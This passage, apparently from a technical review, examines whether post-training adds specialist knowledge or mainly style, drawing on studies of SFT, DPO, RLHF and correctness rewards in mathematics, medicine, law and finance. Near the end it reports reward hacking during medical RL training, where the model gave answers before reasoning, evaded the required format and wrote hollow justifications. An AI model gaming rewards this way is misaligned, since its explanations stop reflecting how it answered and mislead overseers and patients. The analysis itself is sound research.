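Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35 in mathematics but only 1.10 in programming. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it would take the mathematics score past 100% at about 280,000 examples, but over the range tested there was no sign that a few examples were enough for the full improvement.

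The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. They also asked GPT-4o which model's answers were better, using LIMA's own instructions for judges:

| Training examples | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: GPT-4o's choice | Multi-step questions: correct | Multi-step questions: GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
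| From the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, overwhelmingly preferred the model that got a third as many answers right. A developer who chose between the two checkpoints by win rate would have lost most of the mathematical skill. On the multi-step questions, though, the judge favoured the more accurate model, so a preference for chatty answers doesn't always outweigh correctness.

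Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They point to a close correlation between reasoning errors and total mistakes ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics, against 0.93 for formatting errors). The correlation adds little evidence, because they compared only four levels of training and looked for reasoning errors only in wrong answers. The continued rise in accuracy once the format was right is stronger evidence.

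That rise could still be elicitation, like the gains in recall from reinforcement learning. For a cleaner test, the researchers collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, so pretraining could not have supplied the facts. One event was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and the harder question about it asked who the father of that song's artist was. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score on these harder questions from 12% to 37%. A version first trained on multi-step questions about older facts rose from 27% to 55%.

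So post-training can add facts, and it can prepare a model to use facts it receives later. This refutes the hypothesis only in its strictest form, since "almost entirely" still allows a model to learn a hundred news items in post-training. The developer also supplied the facts as text. Raghavendra and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left RLHF for later work.

### Changing only the final choice of words

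If post-training is a matter of style, it should be possible to reproduce it by changing how a model picks its words and nothing else. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried this with Llama 2. A model's final layer multiplies the activations it receives, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to give every possible next token a score:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

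The researchers trained only $W$ in the base model, so that its next-token probabilities would match the chat model's. The rest of the network stayed fixed and, given the same text, computed exactly what it had before. The researchers call whatever this training restores "superficial knowledge".

| Version of Llama 2 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
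|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| 7B base, new final layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 4.34 |
| 13B base, new final layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0 | 1.00 |

The new final layer restored all of post-training's improvement on the safety and toxicity tests, which makes sense if a safe answer depends mostly on starting with a refusal. It restored 53% of the smaller model's gain in mathematics and 62% of the larger model's. For truthfulness, it restored nearly all of the smaller model's gain but only two-thirds of the larger model's.

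One of the mathematics problems is to find the cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, the model opened with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694.

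In this example, a change of style fixed most of the reasoning, because opening with a different phrase led the model to multiply before adding. But the remaining error was a single digit, and correcting it would barely affect a count of changed tokens.

"Superficial" here describes where in the network the change occurs. The change is not small, since the final layer of the 7-billion-parameter model contains about 131 million parameters. Changes elsewhere in the network can also leave a model's knowledge intact. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers to read what each model represented internally. In every model, the classifiers could tell true statements containing a negation from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered questions about such statements poorly, and post-training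 corrected their answers.

On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint from every stage, this happened during supervised fine-tuning, because of changes in the early layers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis in terms of how the models represent the text. But a model that represents a fact and doesn't use it can't help a patient, so getting the model to use that fact can matter as much as teaching it a new one.

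The repair may not work for every kind of text, either. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages reversed.

### The shortest program that does the task

Much of this dispute comes from LIMA's vague terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity measured in bits:

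$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The complexity of a task $T$ is the length of the shortest program $P_\theta$ that reaches a target score $\delta$ on it. The program can use the model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

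No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Each one sets an upper limit on the true complexity. They built them in three ways:

- The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- The program contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds them to the model.
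- The program contains a prompt, as in URIAL, and leaves the weights alone.

The programs store examples and prompts in compressed form, using the model itself to compress them. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. A program's length therefore depends mainly on the content the model wouldn't have predicted.

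All the pretrained models started below 30% on GSM8K. A program of 151 kilobytes brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%, but one of only 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, had already brought it to 72.2%. The smaller program's length suggests that it was one of the prompting programs, in which the code alone takes up 3,704 bits. If so, the prompt itself was only about 82 bytes. That is too short to teach arithmetic, so the model must have known nearly all of it already.

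The researchers then compared base models with their post-trained versions. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) made little difference to the score. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, and the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes.

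The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It matches the size of a complete copy of SmolLM3, which suggests that the program contained the whole retrained model. The data used for that training takes up only about 4 megabytes, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training should in principle do as well at less than a thousandth of the length. The gap for Olmo, a factor of about 500, is a better guide.

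Vergara-Browne and colleagues take the shorter programs as a sign that post-training makes earlier learning easier to use. Their measure can't establish this, because the program would be just as short if the model had learned the task from nothing during post-training and stored the information in its weights. As they acknowledge, both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it, and no program they tried raised the base model's score to that level.

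The definition resolves some of the earlier objections. A power law no longer contradicts the hypothesis, because a higher target may need a longer program. Retraining the final layer is a poor way of finding short programs, so what it fails to restore isn't necessarily deep. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for program length or score, and without one it is hard to think of a result that would refute the hypothesis.

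School mathematics is also close to a best case, because a few methods solve most of the problems and the model has seen them many times. Prescribing drugs safely depends on thousands of separate doses and interactions, and the program would have to contain each one that the model lacked. Lin and colleagues' prompts included some medical topics, but neither they nor the other researchers measured professional work in medicine or law. A useful next measurement would be how many bytes it takes to bring a base model up to a pharmacist's standard.

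### How much 100,000 choices can carry

A preference between two answers, like a verdict of right or wrong, carries at most one bit of information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that, more generally, a choice among $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If a hospital collects 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, the choices therefore add at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, to the information in the texts being compared.

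As plain text, 12.5 kilobytes holds about 2,000 words, though compression would fit in more. A large medical textbook has more than a million words. At an optimistic 20 bits per fact, 12.5 kilobytes could hold 5,000 facts, but only if every choice were used to encode them.

Mistaken choices lower the limit further. Take the invented raters who chose the correct answer in 68% of comparisons. If either answer is equally likely to be the correct one, each choice reveals this much about which it is:

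$$1+0.68\log_2 0.68+0.32\log_2 0.32\approx 0.10 \text{ bits}$$

All 100,000 choices together would then carry about 1.2 kilobytes of information about correctness.

A small amount of information can still make a large difference to how well a model performs. Suppose a model has picked up two habits from its training text, reading the side of the lung from the X-ray and always writing "left". If the first is right 95% of the time and the second 50%, a single bit that switches the model from the second to the first raises its accuracy by 45 percentage points. The model learns no radiology from that bit, since it could already read the image.

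Experiments with correctness rewards suggest that real training can work in much this way. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit of information for each attempt at a problem, so training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. In the company's experiments, the smallest standard adapter learned as well from these rewards as a model with all its weights trained.

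In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) and report that this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The size of that gain is doubtful, because their main results table gives the untrained model 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. Across six mathematics tests, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. The untrained scores again come from the other team, so part of the gain may reflect differences in how the two teams ran the tests. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If it did, it is even more likely that the training selected abilities the model already had rather than taught it new ones.

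*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, suggests why reinforcement learning can improve a model with so few bits of information. Pretraining supplies vastly more, but most of it concerns which word comes next, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning can't teach something that takes many bits to learn, such as a language from scratch. A smaller share of the information in human preferences concerns success at the task, since much of it reflects length and tone.

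The 12.5-kilobyte limit applies only to the choices, and the texts can carry far more information. If radiologists write the 100,000 preferred reports, at 100 words each, DPO trains directly on 10 million words of expert text. Classic RLHF does not train the model directly on that text, but a large reward model might have learned in its own pretraining about a dangerous drug combination that none of the raters had come across. It would give lower scores to answers that recommend the combination, and the smaller model would learn to avoid it. The smaller model would gain this specialist knowledge through RLHF, but not from the human feedback.

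## Preference training tested on specialist tasks

Only experiments can show how much preference training changes a model's specialist answers in practice. An early one appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version that had been through RLHF. Their average scores were almost the same:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
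|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced sommelier exam (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, and much of this is probably chance. The 13-point drop in microeconomics, for example, comes from a difference of four questions. The average also gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as the 1,080 medical questions. The RLHF model got about 34 fewer of the medical questions right, which could be chance or a small real loss.

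Each prompt contained sample questions with worked explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a multiple-choice answer. A base model can continue this pattern without any training as an assistant, so differences in how well the models follow instructions should have had little effect on the scores. OpenAI published no such comparison for essays and other written answers, because its method probably favoured a model that follows instructions. GPT-4's well-known score on a simulated bar exam, in the top 10% of test takers, comes from the RLHF model alone.

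The nearly equal averages are good evidence that RLHF neither added nor removed much of the knowledge these exams test, but weaker evidence about reasoning. A multiple-choice question about a patient lists the right diagnosis among the options, whereas a doctor has to think of it and may first have to notice that a test is missing. A model can also rule out three poor options without knowing why the fourth is right. OpenAI did not describe its preference data, and other data might have had a different effect.

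RLHF did change how well GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. OpenAI found that the base model was very well calibrated on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. This may be because RLHF favours choosing the likeliest answer every time. Suppose a base model gives option A a probability of 70% on questions where A is right 70% of the time. If raters reward correct answers, the model gets more reward by choosing A every time than by choosing it 70% of the time, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

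Some of the lost information seems recoverable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that asking GPT-4 for its confidence gave better-calibrated estimates than its answer probabilities did. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical licensing exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time.

### Five clinical tasks

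The best evidence against the claim comes from clinical medicine. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five tasks, first with SFT and then with DPO on the same examples. They call the starting models "base", but both had already been through post-training as assistants. The tasks were:

- **Urinary infection:** decide whether a passage describes an infection, which requires both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms.
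- **Laboratory values:** choose among three causes of low blood sodium, using three test results.
- **Board questions:** answer medical licensing questions without seeing the options. At least two physicians graded each answer.
- **Summaries:** condense a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences.
- **Triage:** sort real messages from patients at Stanford's clinics by urgency, and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

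The table shows the scores at the start, after SFT and after DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Laboratory values (F1) | 0.18 → 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Board questions (correct) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
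| Triage: who should reply (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

The journal version, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), has the same main figures but leaves out the laboratory task. Mistral's score after SFT on the task of deciding who should reply is 0.58 in the text but 0.52 in the abstract.

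On the 410 board questions, DPO added about 33 correct answers for Llama and 29 for Mistral, both statistically significant gains. The models had not trained on these questions, and the physicians accepted an answer only if it was equivalent to the official one or equally correct. Preference training can therefore improve the accuracy of a model's answers, not only change their tone. In triage, DPO significantly improved results in three of the four comparisons, but the correct labels all came from one physician on the team, who had also removed the ambiguous messages. Labels from a second physician at another clinic would show whether the models had learned triage in general or one doctor's way of doing it.

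### Whether DPO led to "deeper interpretation"

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word-association" reasoning, while DPO's contrast between right and wrong answers enables "deeper interpretation". The results across tasks only partly support this. Savage and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain from DPO on urinary infections to the task's simplicity, but both models already scored at least 0.97 after SFT and had almost no room to improve.

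The laboratory task left plenty of room for improvement, and it is the closest of the five to a direct test of interpretation. Every case has the same wording, so the diagnosis depends only on the three test results. The three diagnoses are equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would have an average F1 of about 0.17, and random guessing would give about 0.33. After DPO, Llama scored 0.27 and Mistral 0.16, so neither had learned to use the numbers. Small models may be weak with numbers, and there were only 700 training cases, but the result is still evidence against a general gain in interpretation.

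The board questions are stronger evidence, but the preferred answer in each training pair came from the exam's answer key, not from a person's choice. The rejected answer was a wrong option from the same question. A correctness reward could have used the same answer key without any pairs. The result is good evidence that DPO can use specialist content when the pairs contain it, but it doesn't show that human choices contain it. To test that, researchers could have physicians choose between pairs of model-written answers without seeing the answer key, then train the model on those choices and grade it on the same 410 questions.

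The DPO data also included a plausible wrong answer to each question, while the SFT data had only the right answers. A fairer comparison would include the wrong answers in the SFT data, for example by training the model to write that the diagnosis is one disease and not the other. If SFT then did as well as DPO, the extra information would explain the gain.

In triage, the rejected answer added no information, because a message labeled urgent can't also be non-urgent. A short calculation shows how the two methods differ in this case. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, with $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the value of $z$ in the SFT checkpoint. If the model only ever gives one of the two labels, the losses are

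$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The SFT and DPO losses both fall as $z$ rises, but they weight the messages differently. The SFT gradient with respect to $z$ is proportional to $1-p$, so a message with $p=0.01$ counts 99 times as much as one with $p=0.99$. DPO starts with equal gradients for every message, because $z=z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for all of them. DPO is therefore a second round of training on the same labels with different weights. This can improve the score, but the "negative examples" add no information beyond the labels.

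Extra training could explain part of the gain on any of the tasks. DPO started from the best SFT checkpoint and went through the same examples again, using two to four times as much computing time as SFT. The team also tried up to 12 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO, but only four learning rates for SFT. They had chosen the length of training by when the error on held-out examples stopped falling, so more SFT might not have helped. Continuing SFT from the same checkpoint for as long as DPO ran, and trying as many settings, would test this.

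The summaries are the weakest evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, an older Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. DPO raised scores by only 0.13 and 0.10 points, and these gains could mean that the summaries had become more accurate or merely more like GPT-4's. Physicians could settle this by checking the summaries against the discharge notes for errors and omissions, without knowing which model wrote them.

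It is also unclear how much medicine the models learned during training. Llama rose from 7% to 28% after SFT on about 4,100 questions, which suggests that it already had some of the knowledge but did not use it. Sampling 128 answers to each test question before training, as Yang and colleagues did for factual recall, would show how many correct answers the starting model could already produce.

### When the pairs differ in tone

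DPO had a very different effect in Tsai and Chen (2025), *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*. They had a language model rewrite real doctors' replies in a more soothing tone, then trained a small Llama model to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals. The answers' average score for emotional content, as rated by a model, was 0.54 before training, 0.64 after SFT on the rewritten replies and 0.67 after DPO. Word overlap with the doctors' original replies, measured by BLEU-1, rose from 12.8 to 27.3 with SFT but only to 23.8 with DPO.

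Tsai and Chen suggest that both replies in a pair contained much of the same medical knowledge, so the model learned little medicine from comparing them. As with the X-ray reports, the model learned mainly from the differences between the two replies. In one example, a patient asks about burning and tingling in the feet. The SFT model's reply suggests nerve damage and recommends a neurologist and a scan of the spine. The DPO model's reply offers an appointment and a good deal of comfort, but no possible diagnosis.

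Word overlap is a poor measure of medical accuracy, though. KTO, a preference method that trains on single answers labelled good or bad, scored slightly higher than SFT on overlap with the doctors' replies, but in the same example the KTO model's answer gave long-term use of a drug as the cause when the patient had taken it for only a few days.

### Paying for examples or comparisons

A hospital or law firm training a model on a limited budget has to decide whether its experts should write answers or compare them. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this trade-off in more than 1,000 training runs. They used base models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and divided up to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference pairs. The tasks were summarisation, general helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics, so the results may not carry over to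 specialist work.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With more examples, it usually worked better to make a larger share of them preference pairs. On every task except instruction-following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, however, the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

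These comparisons assume that an example answer and a preference pair cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, an example answer cost about twice as much as a preference judgement. The ratio could be quite different for specialists, since a lawyer may need almost as long to check two long answers as to write one.

Preference training worked poorly when it started from a base model, especially in mathematics. Results on tests such as GSM8K improved by 15 to 20% when up to a tenth of the budget was used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand. To see why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to mathematics problems. The base model often gave a number without working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, its answers were about twice as long and more often had several steps, but it had not learned the required format and was barely more accurate.

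In one problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels that cost $99 together. The base model answered $200, and the version trained only on preference pairs repeated the same meaningless sum until the end of its answer. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the model set out its steps clearly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After further training on 9,000 preference pairs, it gave the correct price, $104.

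The base model had to learn both a step-by-step style and correct arithmetic from the same comparisons. GPT-4o scored the answers on both, so a well-formatted wrong answer beat a badly formatted wrong one. The new style was also very different from the base model's usual writing, and DPO penalises moving away from the reference model. Weakening this penalty by lowering $\beta$ improved the mathematics scores slightly. In an online summary of the work, Raghavendra argues that once a model has learned the style through SFT, it can use the weak signal from each comparison to improve its reasoning.

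The source of the preference data may have contributed to the problem. The answers in the pairs came from a Llama model that had already undergone SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples, so they resembled an SFT checkpoint's output much more than a base model's. Repeating the experiment with pairs generated by the base model would show how much this mismatch mattered.

Savage and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their models had been through general post-training and then SFT on the task. The models had probably learned how to present an answer before DPO began. In the board-question pairs, the main remaining difference was which answer was correct.

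### Court summaries and legal answers

Few trials of preference training in law or finance report correctness as well as preference. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) report both in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*. They trained two models to summarise rulings of Iceland's supreme court: GPT-SW3, a small model pretrained on Nordic languages, and Llama 2 7B. An attorney ranked the summaries of 25 rulings and scored each from 1 to 5 for legal accuracy. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a lawyer.

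| Model | ROUGE-1 | Average rank (lower is better) | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, SFT | 0.283 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3, RLHF | 0.269 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2, SFT | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.52 |

Preference training improved legal accuracy in only one of the three comparisons, despite the improvement claimed in the paper's abstract. The attorney ranked the RLHF summaries slightly higher than the SFT ones but scored them slightly lower for accuracy, by three points in total across 25 rulings. Accuracy fell more after DPO on GPT-SW3, by 18 points in total, even though this version had the highest ROUGE score. It was the only version to get full marks for accuracy on any ruling, but it often scored 1 or 2, and Harðarson and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted the small training set. All the models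 scored far below the lawyers' summaries, which averaged 4.8.

Lawyers' choices seem to have played little part in the training. The team used ROUGE to select the model that wrote summaries for the preference pairs, and suggests that human feedback would have helped at that stage. The trial is therefore a weak test of what a model can learn from lawyers' preferences.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to put legal content into the preference pairs. In *LexReward*, they scored answers separately for style, for legal elements such as facts and statutes, and for the order and correctness of the reasoning. DPO on pairs built from these scores improved all three. They also trained a separate reward model for each quality, and reinforcement learning with each model improved the quality it scored. Lawyers would still need to check the answers independently of these scores.

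*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found DPO more effective than SFT on legal preference pairs. But the test measured whether the trained model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which is close to what DPO trains a model to do. The result doesn't show whether the model would write better legal answers.

### Market sentiment and investment ratings

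In finance, researchers have mostly built preference pairs from known outcomes or labels. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025), in *FinDPO*, trained Llama 3 8B to classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The preferred answer was the correct label, and the rejected answer was a wrong one, taken from the model's own mistakes where possible. The pairs therefore record which label was correct, although the paper describes the training as alignment with human preferences. GPT supplied the labels for almost half of the texts.

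Iacovides and colleagues report that FinDPO outperformed existing SFT models by 11% on average. The SFT models were built on older and sometimes much smaller language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. SFT on the same Llama model with the same labels would be the right control. In a simulation on news from 2015 to 2021, a trading strategy based on FinDPO earned 67% a year after trading costs. But Llama 3 came out in 2024, and its pretraining data may have covered what happened to the companies after the news was published.

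*Fin-Bias* (2026) used DPO to make models less likely to follow analysts' opinions when predicting investment ratings. To create each preferred answer, the researchers removed the analysts' opinions, gave the model the actual rating based on market data and asked it to write reasoning that led to that rating. Training reduced the tendency to follow analysts and made the ratings more accurate. Since the model was given the rating before it wrote the reasoning, the training could also have taught it to justify a rating convincingly after the fact. A test on ratings from after the model's pretraining data ends would show whether it could predict results it could not have read about.

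## Rewards that check correctness or follow an expert's rubric

In several experiments where DPO improved specialist answers, the preferred answer came from an exam key or a list of correct labels rather than from a person choosing between answers. Correctness rewards use such a key directly, and rubric rewards can use criteria written by experts. Both put specialist content into the reward, so they are a fairer test of what reinforcement learning can add in a specialist field.

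### One training step with an answer key

MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, includes one about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and feels burning when she urinates. The options are five antibiotics and "None of the above", and the correct answer is nitrofurantoin. A training step on questions like this one has four parts. The numbers are the settings that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used to train models in six other fields:

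1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 questions, reasoning first and then giving a final answer.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. For each question, the training algorithm (here GRPO) measures how far each reward lies above or below the average for the group of 16.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

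If 4 of the 16 answers choose nitrofurantoin, the rescaled reward, called the advantage, is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. For an answer $y$ with advantage $A$, the algorithm increases

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so a correct answer stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the answer was written. The limit is there because the algorithm makes eight updates from each batch of answers before the model writes new ones.

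The checker scores only the final answer, not the reasoning. One of the four correct answers may explain which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy while another is a lucky guess, and both get +1.73. With six options, a model that guesses is right one time in six, so about 95% of its groups of 16 will contain at least one correct answer. Multiple choice therefore avoids the problem of a model never producing the correct answer, because that answer is among the options. However, it often rewards guesses, which rarely happens in mathematics.

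### Training on medical exam questions

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on about 10,000 MedQA questions with a correctness reward. A correct letter scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but an answer scored −1 if it didn't put its reasoning in one marked section and its letter in another. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates an answer's expected score with a second trained network instead of a group average.

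On new MedQA questions, the trained model did about as well as a model fine-tuned on the same training questions and their answer letters. The trained model was about 8 percentage points more accurate on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test that neither model had trained on. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large on that many questions.

But those 8 points are the advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not over the base model, and the two models differed in how they answered as well as in how they were trained. The fine-tuned model had learned to give an answer letter immediately, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on worked explanations would show how much of the gap came from the reasoning and how much from the reward.

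A second useful control would be to shuffle the answer key. If training with the shuffled key also raised the health score, the gain could not have come from the key's medical content. Researchers have reported gains in mathematics even from inaccurate rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that many such results appear only when the model can already solve the task if given several attempts. On harder tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning still worked, but shortcuts such as inaccurate rewards mostly did not.

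The model also learned habits that Zhang and colleagues call reward hacking. At first it ignored the required layout, then followed it with very long responses, then with more concise ones. Next it began its reasoning with the answer, as in "The correct answer is C", and justified the choice afterwards. When the researchers penalised this, the model gave the answer early in other ways. Later it wrote its reasoning before the section marked for it and put only the name of the diagnosis inside. By the end of training it had mostly returned to reasoning in the marked section.

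Giving the answer letter first doesn't make it less likely to be correct, but the explanation no longer shows how the model reached it. Even explanations in the expected format could be empty. When asked which drug to add for a man with asthma and acute chest pain, the model recommended beta-blockers, then rejected propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient". It rejected three other drugs with the same phrase and never mentioned the man's asthma, the obvious reason to avoid propranolol.

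### Scoring the facts and the reasoning separately

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) tries to assess a model's explanation as well as the letter it chooses as its answer. GPT-4o splits each explanation into steps, and the explanation gets two scores. One is the knowledge index, for which GPT-4o extracts the medical claim in each step and checks it against medical textbooks. The index is the share of steps whose claims GPT-4o judges to agree with the textbooks.

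The second score, information gain, measures how much each step helps to predict the correct answer. After every step, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model estimates the probability of that answer. The researchers convert this probability into perplexity (PPL), which falls as the probability rises. Information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 clinical questions. SFT used worked explanations, while reinforcement learning used the same cases with only the final answers:

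| Training | Knowledge index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 |
| SFT | 63.4 | 0.22 |

The paper concludes that SFT adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning, while reinforcement learning improves both. The first half of that depends heavily on how the score works. When the falls in perplexity over $t$ steps are added up, everything between the first value and the last cancels:

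$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1}-\mathrm{PPL}_i\big)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0-\mathrm{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The starting value, $\mathrm{PPL}_0$, depends only on the question and is the same for every model, so if two explanations end up equally convincing, only their number of steps can make their scores differ. Taking 77% more steps to reach the same point would be enough to lower the score from 0.39 to 0.22. The paper reports that SFT adds redundant steps, so the lower score may mean that the model became wordier, not worse at reasoning.

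Reinforcement learning supplied no medical text beyond questions and final answers, yet it raised the knowledge index about three-quarters as much as SFT did. The paper attributes this to the model learning to avoid reasoning that contains false facts. In its example of a patient who loses hearing after chemotherapy, the SFT model names carboplatin as the cause and gets the drug's mechanism wrong, while the version with further reinforcement learning correctly names cisplatin. One example can't establish that explanation, though it fits the evidence on factual recall that rewards mostly bring out facts a model already has. The index measures only the share of claims that are correct, so it can also rise because a model makes fewer risky claims.

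Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 52.8% to 60.0%. The knowledge index rose by less than a point and information gain did not change, so neither score explains the improvement. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, accuracy rose by 7 points while the knowledge index fell by nearly 5.

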